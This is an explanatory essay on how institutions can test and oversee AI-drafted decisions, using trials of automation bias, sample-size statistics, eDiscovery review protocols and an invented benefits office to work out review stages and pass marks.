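The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed because the upper limit was below 1.20. The data are still compatible with 18% more interval cancers, or roughly one extra case per 3,000 women, and the apparent 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Sensitivity improved by a statistically significant amount, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

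MASAI followed women long enough for missed cancers to appear, which makes it far more informative than a count of how often radiologists agreed with the software. It did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). Because it tested the process as a whole, it does not show how often radiologists noticed that the software was wrong.

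The trial also tested only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. A clinic that installed the newer version would not send the same women to double reading as it would with the version used in the trial.

Two randomised colonoscopy trials described by Sánchez provide further favourable evidence. They tested software that points out possible adenomas during the examination. In the trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of those examined with the software, compared with 40.4% of those examined without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

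When software marks a spot on an image, the doctor can inspect that spot immediately, whereas a caseworker who receives a finished decision has to reconstruct the reasons for it before she can judge it. This difference may be why these results are so much better than those for diagnosis with a chatbot.

Some experiments with language models have also had favourable results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which physicians' notes after chatbot-assisted consultations looked no different from other physicians' notes. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

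### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Warning reviewers about doubtful outputs** is supported by a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, again gave physicians trained in AI six cases with AI advice, which contained serious errors in three. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the ratings from the verdicts of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

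The interval is wide, and the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect. The warning may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may recognise inserted errors more easily than the mistakes language models make on their own, which different models often have in common. An office that wants such a warning should test it on real wrong drafts, and should check separately what happens when a wrong draft gets a green light.

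The evidence for training reviewers is weaker than its popularity suggests. Flawed advice misled physicians in both trials even though they had been trained. But neither trial included untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have partly protected them.

Explanations have produced mixed results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. The second finding is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations can also raise people's overall accuracy while lowering their catch rate. If a system is right 95% of the time, people persuaded to accept everything it produces will also be right 95% of the time, but they will catch none of its errors.

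*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Spatola cites a plausible claim from a Stanford analysis that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A link from an income figure to the matching line on the payslip would make checking easier than doing the task unaided, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning probably would not.

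The labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed that judging before seeing the AI's answer protects a person's first opinion. It is less certain to protect the final decision, because people can still abandon a correct first opinion. Sánchez offers a framework in which a physician forms hypotheses first and then treats the AI's output as one item of evidence, but says that nobody has shown that this affects patient outcomes. Because the method is slow, an office might reserve it for claims where a mistake would be critical.

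**Workload limits** have the least direct evidence. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept cases routinely instead of scrutinizing them. This fits what is known about vigilance, but he reports no trial in which reviewers with fewer cases caught more errors. MASAI reduced radiologists' total reading by changing which examinations got a second reader. It did not test whether a lighter load made each reader more careful. A deployer could find out by randomly assigning teams different quotas during a seeded-error test.

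### When review helps

Review works best when the reviewer is good at the task without the AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. They suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves. They did not test that explanation, but it would account for the physicians who ignored much of GPT-4's good advice.

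This is a problem for the usual argument for oversight, in which the institution improves the software and keeps the reviewer to catch the remaining errors. As the software improves, the institution needs more capable reviewers or a different job for them.

Dividing the work is the most promising alternative. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI handling separate parts of a task did better than people alone, and better than whichever of the two performed better alone. Such designs used to be rare. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance. Neither analysis can prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In MASAI, a randomised trial, one such arrangement worked for reading mammograms, but a benefits office can't use that single result to decide how to split its own work.

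The office could start by comparing the information available to the software and to the caseworker. The software can apply the rates and calculate the payment, and a caseworker can telephone a claimant whose payslips contradict the tenancy agreement. If the caseworker only rereads a calculation that the software does more accurately, the experiments give little reason to expect her to improve it. Her review is more likely to help when she has evidence that the software lacked, can check it quickly, and has written rules for when to overrule the draft.

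## How many cases to review, and when review may be reduced

Before an office lets any drafts go out unread, it has to know how rare the software's serious errors are. It can learn this only by reviewing a sample, and the sample size depends mainly on the error rate the office wants to rule out. For critical errors, such as a wrongful refusal of housing support, the office hopes to find none, so the calculation starts by assuming that reviewers find none in the sample.

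### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of all drafts contain a critical error. A random draft is free of one with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent drafts are all free of one with probability (1 − *p*)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n* for all but small samples. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for samples above 30, as a reminder that a surgeon who has not yet had a disastrous complication may not have operated often enough to see one.

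If the invented benefits office reads 250 random drafts and finds no critical error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the critical error rate is about 1.2%. With 50,000 claims a year, that could still mean almost 600 critical errors. The office needs 299 clean drafts to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A single critical error changes these numbers a good deal. With one error among 250 drafts, the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. With one among 299 it is about 1.6%, and with one among 2,995 about 0.16%, so in both cases the office can no longer make the claim for which it chose the sample. It would have had to plan a larger one:

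| Critical errors found | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1% | Drafts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A less strict standard requires far fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software agents in simulated environments, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

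Statisticians also differ on what a 95% limit means here. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, treats the limit as the upper end of a two-sided interval, so he looks for the rate that would give a clean sample 2.5% of the time. On that convention, 250 clean drafts rule out only rates above about 1.5%, and a claim of "below 1%" requires 368 clean drafts. Either convention is defensible, but the test plan has to specify which one it uses.

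The upper limit is a poor basis for budgeting. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations. An office with 299 clean drafts that hired enough appeals staff for 500 critical errors a year would be planning for the highest error rate that is plausible given its sample. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known about the rate. This is sensible for planning, but a deployer that does it in a safety test has to defend its prior beliefs to people who may not share them.

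### Errors too rare to test for

A small sample also makes a good system more likely to fail. Suppose the true rate of critical errors is 0.2%, well below the 1% that the office wants to rule out. A sample of 299 drafts would contain no critical errors only 55% of the time, so the system would fail almost half the time. With 473 drafts and one critical error permitted, it would pass about 76% of the time. An office that wants a fair test should therefore estimate the system's likely error rate, perhaps from a pilot, before settling on the smallest permissible sample.

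Some errors are too rare to measure with any practical sample. If a critical error occurs in one draft in 10,000, the invented office will make five a year, and it would have to review about 30,000 drafts without finding one to show that the rate is no higher. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on 520 test prompts is 77% as likely when the harm rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result provides little evidence about rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000.

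In Kaur's view, such tests can still be useful. At a harm rate of 1%, a few hundred prompts are enough, and the sample size can be calculated before the test. For the rarest harms, assurance has to come from something other than these tests. The benefits office could, for instance, prevent the software from issuing any refusal of housing support, which would protect claimants without an estimate of how often the software would have refused wrongly.

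### Random samples and separate minimums

All these figures assume that the drafts are independent and that the office drew them at random from the work the system will do. The first 300 drafts on a Monday are not a random sample if people with urgent claims apply at the weekend. The drafts are not independent if staff produced them by writing ten versions of each of 30 claims. The software will probably handle all ten versions alike, so the sample is worth closer to 30 cases than 300, and 30 clean cases rule out only rates above about 9.5%. Kaur lists representative inputs as a separate requirement from sample size, because a larger sample of the wrong cases is still unrepresentative.

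A random sample of the whole caseload says little about small groups within it. Suppose the office receives three kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim (invented) | Claims a year | Expected in a random sample of 300 | Upper limit if all of those are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45,000 | 270 | 1.1% |
| Income from several jobs | 4,000 | 24 | 11.7% |
| Income from abroad | 1,000 | 6 | 39% |

Stratified sampling solves this. The office divides the claims into groups and draws a random sample from each, with a minimum sample size for each group. The minimum depends on the error rate to be ruled out and hardly at all on the size of the group, so showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free drafts for the 1,000 people with income from abroad, the same number as for the 45,000 simple claims. If that is too many to review, the office can accept a weaker assurance for the small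 group (59 error-free drafts rule out an error rate of 5%), or it can leave those claims to caseworkers. It should make this choice openly, because the people in the small group bear the uncertainty.

The same sample gives an overall error rate if the office weights each group by its share of the caseload. Suppose the office reads 300 drafts of each kind and counts errors of every severity. It finds 9 wrong among the simple claims (3%), 30 among those with several jobs (10%) and 75 among those with income from abroad (25%). The overall rate is 0.90 × 3% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 25%, or 4%. Without the weights, it would be 12.7%.

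Language, disability and age can define groups too, but testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Each test at 95% confidence gives a system at the limit a 5% chance of passing. If the software's true rate is exactly at the 1% limit in each of ten groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them passes.

### Stopping when the results look good

The 473 in the table above is the right number only if the office would have read 473 drafts whatever it found along the way. Suppose it instead planned to read 299, found one critical error, and then read another 174, passing the system if those were clean. A system whose true rate of critical errors is 1% would then have two chances to pass. It would pass 5.0% of the time after 299 drafts and another 2.6% of the time after 473, for a total of 7.6%. If a second error led to another extension, to 628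 drafts, the total would reach 9.3%, and each further extension would raise it again. Reading drafts one by one and stopping as soon as the results look good also makes a bad system more likely to pass, since even a bad system can produce a run of good drafts by chance.

An office can look early if it allows for that in advance. One valid plan for showing that the critical error rate is below 1% works like this:

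1. Read 350 random drafts. If none contains a critical error, the system passes. If two or more do, it fails.
2. If exactly one does, read 164 more. The system passes only if all of these are free of critical errors.

A system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, 3.0% at the first step and 2.0% at the second, and a worse system is less likely to pass. This test starts with 51 more drafts than the simplest test, but a good system with a rate of 0.2% passes about 75% of the time instead of 55%, and reviewers read about 400 drafts on average.

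This plan lets a team check the result twice. To check it after every draft, the team can instead use a score based on a fair bet. The score starts at 1, each clean draft multiplies it by 1.008, and each critical error multiplies it by 0.208. If the true rate is 1%, the score stays level on average (0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.208 = 1), and if the rate is higher, it tends to shrink. In either case, by a theorem of probability called Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many drafts the team reviews. The office can therefore stop and pass the system as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 376 clean drafts, or 574 if there is one critical error.

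*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate bet of this kind to bound a different quantity, the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. That probability falls as testers discover more kinds, so the method has to track it as it changes, while still allowing a developer to check the bound as often as she likes. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than an older method corrected for repeated checks. The bound excludes kinds of failure that the tester has already seen, on the assumption that the developer can fix or plan for them. A benefits office that knows its software omits disability supplements would still have to measure how often this happens.

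### Document review in litigation

For more than a decade, lawyers have used samples to justify leaving documents unread. In a US civil case, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and a company may have to search millions of emails. Software sorts the emails, and people read only some of them. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), a federal judge first approved such technology-assisted review in 2012.

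Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues define the two usual measures in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and **precision** is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Precision is easy to estimate because people can read what the software selected. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the relevant documents the software discarded, which nobody has counted.

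To fill that gap, reviewers draw a random sample of the discarded documents, called the **elusion sample**, and count the relevant ones. Suppose the review found 1,600 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 documents. If 6 of 1,500 sampled documents are relevant, the elusion rate is 0.4%. That implies about 400 missed documents among the 100,000, so recall is about 1,600 / (1,600 + 400), or 80%.

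The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six documents. At 95% confidence, the review could have missed from about 150 to 870 relevant documents, and its recall could be from 65% to 92%. Recall can also be poor even when the elusion rate is low, if relevant documents are rare. With an elusion rate of 3%, the same review would have missed 3,000 relevant documents and found only 35% of the total.

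The benefits office would face the same calculation if it used an AI grader to decide which drafts caseworkers read. The invented grader described earlier caught 1,560 of the 1,950 wrong drafts, a recall of 80%, and missed 390 among the 47,000 drafts it passed, an elusion rate of 0.8%. A sample of 1,500 unread drafts would contain about 12 wrong ones.

#### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In an antitrust case about chicken prices, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set out how each side had to check its own review. The procedure applied to purely human review as well as to software, with a slightly different split of the sample:

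1. When a party believes its search is complete, it draws 500 random documents from those it marked as relevant, 500 from those a person marked as not relevant, and 2,000 from those the software excluded without human review. If only people did the review, it draws 500 and 2,500 from the first two groups.
2. It mixes the 3,000 documents and removes every sign of which group they came from and how anyone had marked them.
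3. A lawyer who knows the subject reads all of them and decides afresh which are relevant.
4. The party scales up the results for each group to estimate recall, and gives the other side the figures, the verdicts and the relevant documents that the first review had missed, except privileged ones.
5. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they cannot agree, a court-appointed expert decides, and the search and the check may have to start again.

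The sample of documents already marked as relevant matters because the first reviewers may have marked too many, which would inflate the recall figure. Hiding the earlier verdicts keeps them from influencing the people doing the check, as a visible suggestion influenced the labellers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number is not decisive. The parties also have to look at what the review missed, because missing ten copies of a routine newsletter matters less than missing one email that fixes a price. A benefits office can adopt the sampling and the rule about examining what was missed, but it should not adopt the 70% to 80% range, which reflects what is reasonable between two companies in a lawsuit. If the office's review misses a wrongful refusal, the claimant has no opposing lawyer to look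 for it.

#### Review by generative AI

Courts have only begun to rule on language models that make the final decision about whether a document is relevant. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (Northern District of California, order docketed 1 July 2026), LinkedIn used such a tool and had people check samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. Toal and colleagues report that the judge treated the tool like any other technology-assisted review and refused the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. The judge did not consider the number of documents the tool would sort, 204,444, sufficient reason to grant it.

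Six days later another judge in the same district entered a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had negotiated. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) says that each side must disclose its models and prompts, report any change to a prompt within three business days, and sample the documents that the AI excluded. The sample must give 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%, but recall could still be very low if relevant documents are rare.

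Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases and draws the lesson that a party that wants such figures has to agree on them at the start. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Schulte order does not bind other courts. The order settled who may see the figures but did not decide whether the tool was accurate. Minerva26's lesson also applies to a deployer, which should write access to prompts, version numbers and test results into its contract with the provider.

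The sample size is also open to negotiation. According to the law firm Sidley, one side in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the other proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the first proposal requires about 3,400 documents and the second fewer than 400.

At a legal technology conference in March 2026, a mock judge found generative AI review defensible because of its recall and precision. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objects that this reliance on familiar numbers is the problem. He is right that recall alone cannot show which documents a tool misses or whether it misses the same kind every time. The Broiler Chicken protocol partly answers this objection by letting the other side read the missed documents.

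### Releasing in stages

The benefits office can use the same methods to reduce review in stages. It starts with approval, where a caseworker reads every draft before it goes out. It then moves to retrospective review, where each decision goes out at once and a caseworker reads it within a few days. Finally, caseworkers read only a random sample. Utah adopted similar stages for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

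Each move needs conditions in writing before the stage begins, including conditions for moving back. Without them, a team under pressure will find reasons to move forward, and nobody will want to be the one who brings back the queue. An invented set of conditions might look like this:

| Stage | What caseworkers read | Condition for moving forward | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every draft, before it goes out | The group of claims passes the two-step plan (350 drafts, then 164) | If a later test fails, the office withdraws the software for that group |
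| Retrospective review | Every decision, within five working days | A fresh sample passes the same plan, and corrections reach claimants before the payment date | Caseworkers find more than 15 critical errors in a month |
| Random sampling | 300 decisions a month | None | Reviewers find three or more critical errors in a month's sample |

The conditions apply to each group of claims separately, so simple claims can reach random sampling while claims with income from abroad are still at the approval stage. Some decisions should never leave the approval stage, because retrospective review protects people only if the office can undo the mistake in time. If a family loses its flat in the four days before a caseworker reads the refusal, correcting it does little to help them.

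The evidence for reducing review has to come from a sample of cases that reviewers judge before seeing the AI's draft, because a year of approvals with few corrections may only mean that caseworkers missed the errors.

The limit of three errors in the last row is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the true rate of critical errors is 0.2%, a monthly sample of 300 will contain three or more about 2% of the time, or one false alarm every three or four years. If the rate rises to 1%, the sample will trigger the alarm 58% of the time in a given month and 92% of the time within three months. Random sampling can therefore detect that a system has become worse, but it corrects almost none of the individual mistakes. Over three months at the 1% rate, the office will send out about 125 critical errors, nearly all of them unreviewed.

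An office may also want to skip review for the claims where the software is most confident in its draft. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a method for this. Experts evaluate answers from a pilot, and the method uses their evaluations to test several candidate release rules at once. It then selects the rule expected to release the most answers, among those that keep the error rate in unreviewed answers below a set limit with a set level of statistical confidence. Each rule has to be tested on the answers it would release, because the average error rate over all answers is a poor estimate of the rate among the confident ones.

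It is important to test the rules together because the best of many can look good by chance, as can a result when testing stops early. With ten candidate rules, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk by ten, and each rule then requires 528 clean drafts instead of 299 to show a critical error rate below 1%.

### Whether there are enough reviewers

A review plan works only if staff have time to carry it out. Suppose checking a draft properly takes 12 minutes, a caseworker has 1,250 hours a year for checking after leave, training and telephone calls, and a tenth of all claims are refusals, which the office always approves before they go out. For the monthly sample, reviewers spend 30 minutes on each claim, deciding it from the file before they open the draft.

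| Stage (invented figures) | Drafts or decisions read a year | Hours | Full-time caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Retrospective review, with refusals approved first | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Random sampling, with refusals approved first | 8,600 | 2,800 | 2.2 |

Retrospective review shortens the wait for claimants but saves no staff time until caseworkers read a sample of drafts instead of all of them. Testing also takes staff time. Putting all three groups of claims through the two-step plan means reading between 1,050 and 1,542 drafts. With two independent reviewers each spending 30 minutes per draft, the total is equivalent to about a year of one caseworker's time.

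Now suppose cuts leave the office with five caseworkers. If they still have to approve all 50,000 drafts, they have seven and a half minutes for each, and the catch rate from a test that gave reviewers 12 minutes per draft no longer applies. Going back to deciding claims without AI would be even harder, because at 30 minutes a claim it would take 20 people.

In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says that his agency no longer has the resources for constant human review. He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework. He relies on continuous monitoring of networks and tools. An official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people in the loop.

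Rojas was talking about an IT department, but the invented office shows that he could be right about staffing. Five people cannot do the work of eight, but they could approve every refusal, approve every claim with several jobs or income from abroad, and run the monthly sample. These tasks take at most 3,800 hours, the work of about three caseworkers, and leave time for appeals and new tests. The plan is reasonable if simple claims have passed their test. If they have not, the office has to delay the release, hire people or accept a longer queue, because a shortage of staff is not evidence that the unread drafts are correct.

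### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies only to the version of the software tested and to the instructions, staff and claims it was tested with. If the provider replaces the model after 200 clean drafts, the office cannot add 99 clean drafts from the new model to make a sample of 299. The office should therefore list in advance which changes invalidate which results.

A new model version needs a full test of its drafts and a new seeded-error test, even if the provider describes it as an improvement. The seeded-error test is needed because caseworkers whose review improved the old version's drafts may make a more accurate version's drafts worse.

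A new prompt, the written instructions that the software gives the model, can change every draft as much as a new model can. When the change is small, the office can run the old and new prompts on the old test claims and have a program compare the amounts, dates and verdicts. If 40 of 900 drafts differ, reviewers need to read only those 40 to see whether the change helped. Repeating this after every adjustment will gradually tune the prompt to the old claims, so the office needs new test claims before a larger release.

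The office has to repeat the seeded-error test when it brings in new caseworkers, raises quotas or redesigns the screen. These changes don't affect the software's error rate, but they can alter the catch rate and the false override rate.

**When the mix of claims changes**, the office may only need to recalculate the overall error rate. Suppose the share of claims with income from abroad rises from 2% to 10% and the share of simple claims falls to 82%. At the error rates measured earlier for each group, the overall rate rises from 4% to about 5.8%, even though the software is the same. If a new kind of claim appears, the office has no error rate for it and must draw a new sample.

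Medical regulators have a formal procedure for planned changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; reissued August 2025, according to FDA's website) recommends a three-part plan in which the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

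The guidance is not binding and is meant for medical device manufacturers, but a benefits office could ask its provider for a similar plan. The provider might agree to update the model twice a year, run the office's test on each update, and keep the old version in place until the new one passes. If the provider can change the model without telling the office, the office cannot know whether its test results apply to the version in use, and it should keep every claim at the approval stage.

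## Choosing the pass mark

The size of a review sample depends on the error rate that an institution wants to rule out. That rate cannot be determined statistically, so someone has to decide what share of wrong decisions is acceptable, and justify it, before the results are in.

In autumn 2026, Pennsylvania's education department proposed new cut scores, the marks that separate one performance level from the next, for tests that about 900,000 students had taken in the spring. Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores* (2026) reports that the change would have rated more students as "advanced". An update was arguably overdue, since the state had last changed its math and reading marks in 2015. But several board members objected that the public had had too little time to comment. Some also thought that a spring of technical glitches, when every district had to test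 online for the first time, was a poor baseline. The board rejected the proposal nine to five, so the state had to go back to the old marks while districts that usually receive their results in August were still waiting. A new mark may well be better than the old one, but it should apply only to later tests.

An institution can justify a pass mark by requiring the AI system to do at least as well as the present process, by setting an absolute limit on harm, by weighing costs and benefits, or by requiring that risk be reduced as far as reasonably practicable. These approaches can produce very different pass marks for the same institution.

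### Parity with the present process

Suppose caseworkers in the invented benefits office now get 3.5% of claims wrong without AI, or 1,750 a year. A pass mark of parity requires AI with review to do no worse. The best argument for parity is that claims would otherwise be decided by these caseworkers, who also make mistakes. A stricter mark could keep out a system that would spare some families a wrong decision.

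To use parity, the office has to measure its current error rate, and people easily overestimate the accuracy of a familiar process. In September 2026, Texas gave about 27,200 students extra credit after experts rechecked short typed answers on the state reading tests. According to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), the state's automated scoring engine had not graded any of those answers.

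A more serious objection is that the present process may be unacceptable. If caseworkers wrongly refuse housing support to 90 families a year, parity allows the new process to wrongly refuse as many. Parity can also be too low a mark when a better result is achievable. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. A mark of parity would have passed a version of the tool that brought no improvement.

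Defenders of parity can rightly reply that keeping the AI out does nothing for the 90 families. But this only means that the office has a problem with its existing service as well as with the AI. Parity works better as a minimum than as a target. A system should normally fail if it makes the service worse, and it may still not be good enough if it only matches the existing service.

### The non-inferiority test

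No sample can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so a test of parity needs a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The office can then run a non-inferiority test, as the MASAI trial did for mammograms.

Suppose the office sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points. It assigns incoming claims at random either to caseworkers alone or to AI with review, and qualified reviewers judge the decisions from both arms under the same rules. The error rates are 3.5% for caseworkers alone and 3.12% for AI with review. With *n* claims in each arm, the standard error (SE) of the difference is

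SE = √[(0.035 × 0.965 + 0.0312 × 0.9688) / n]

The upper one-sided 95% limit is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. AI with review passes if this limit is below the margin.

| Claims in each arm | Standard error (points) | Upper limit on the difference (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.57 | −0.38 + 0.93 = 0.55 | Fail |
| 3,000 | 0.46 | −0.38 + 0.76 = 0.38 | Pass |

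AI with review made fewer errors in both tests. It fails the smaller one because 2,000 claims are too few to rule out that it is more than half a point worse. The office therefore lacks the evidence to release the new process, but it has not shown that the process is inferior. It also cannot add 1,000 claims afterwards to turn the fail into a pass, unless it had planned for a second analysis.

Even with 3,000 claims in each arm, the system would pass only about 60% of the time if the true rates were 3.5% and 3.12%. Raising that to 80% would take about 5,100 claims in each arm, or about 16,700 if the two processes were equally accurate.

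The office can reduce these numbers by having two caseworkers decide each claim, one alone and one with the AI draft, and sending out only one of the decisions. Claims that are hard for both then don't add noise to the comparison. If both processes get the same 2% of claims wrong, testing 2,000 claims this way would put the upper limit at about 0.22 points, which is a clear pass.

### Reasons for a margin, and who bears its risk

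Margins from other fields are a poor guide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia that used a margin of eight percentage points, and an HIV trial that used 12. An eight-point margin would let the benefits office's error rate rise from 3.5% to 11.5%. *CrownGen* (2025), a study of AI-assisted design of dental crowns, notes that dental trials commonly permit 10 to 15 points. The study used the equivalent of five because the earlier trials were not directly comparable.

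A margin is more convincing when the reasons for it are specific. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the researchers gave three reasons for their margin before they computed any results: it was smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect they were studying, and about as large as the random variation between runs. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), which concerns software that detects seizures in newborns, derives its margin from how much human experts disagree. Careless experts could widen such a margin, but the method limits this effect by using the smallest of the bounds it finds.

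In the benefits office, half a point amounts to 250 extra wrong decisions a year. Claimants bear that risk, while the office and the provider benefit from an easier and cheaper test. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that the required sample grows steeply as the margin narrows. If the office halved its margin to 0.25 points, it would need about 10,000 claims in each arm instead of 5,100 for the same 80% chance of passing. The added cost explains why an office would want a wide margin, but a claimant could fairly ask why she should bear more risk to make the test cheaper.

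The half-point margin is also more lenient than it looks, because it allows an error rate of up to 4%, the rate at which the invented software produces wrong drafts. With any wider margin and a large enough sample, the office could pass a process in which nobody reviewed anything. Before setting a margin, the office should check whether a process it would never knowingly accept could pass.

Margins can also accumulate. If the office compares each new version only with the one before, each can be half a percentage point worse and still pass. After four updates, the error rate could rise from 3.5% to 5.5%. Comparing every version with the original 3.5% prevents this.

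### An absolute limit on harm

The office could instead set a limit on severe errors, regardless of how many the present process makes. It might allow at most 50 wrongful refusals of housing support a year, or 0.1% of all claims. Because this limit is based on what claimants are owed, it avoids the objection that the present process may be unacceptable. It is also easy to publish and easy for outsiders to check.

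It is hard to justify setting the limit at 50 wrongful refusals a year rather than 20 or 100. A limit of zero would need no defence, but no sample can show that a process meets it. A limit can also leave claimants worse off. If caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 90 families a year and AI with review would wrongly refuse 60, a limit of 50 rules out the AI, and 30 more families lose their support. The office should therefore hold both processes to the limit. If neither meets it, there is a good case for using the less harmful one under strict conditions, such as a second reader for every refusal, while the office works on the cause of the errors.

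### Expected costs and benefits

The invented office needs 20 caseworkers to decide 50,000 claims without AI, and eight to check the drafts with it. If each caseworker costs 50,000 a year, the software saves 600,000 a year. If an average wrong decision does harm worth 400, the office could make 1,500 more wrong decisions before the harm outweighed the saving, which puts the pass mark at 6.5%. If the harm is worth 2,000, it could make only 300 more, and the pass mark falls to 4.1%.

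This method counts things that the others ignore, such as the harm a strict pass mark does to people who wait months for a decision because the office has too few staff. It also requires the office to state how bad the office considers each kind of error.

But the monetary value assigned to a wrongful refusal is a guess, and changing it here moves the pass mark by more than two points. The office also gets the savings while claimants bear the harm, so a plan can show a net benefit when a few families lose their homes and everyone else gains a little. Cost-benefit analysis is most useful for choosing among systems that already meet the limits protecting claimants.

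### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The benefits office could apply the same test to each possible improvement. Suppose that an average wrong decision does harm worth 400. If showing the payslips beside the draft costs 20,000 a year and prevents 200 wrong decisions, the office spends 100 to prevent each one and should make the change even if the system has already passed. A second caseworker reading every draft would cost 400,000 and might prevent another 100 wrong decisions, or 4,000 for each, so the office could reasonably decline.

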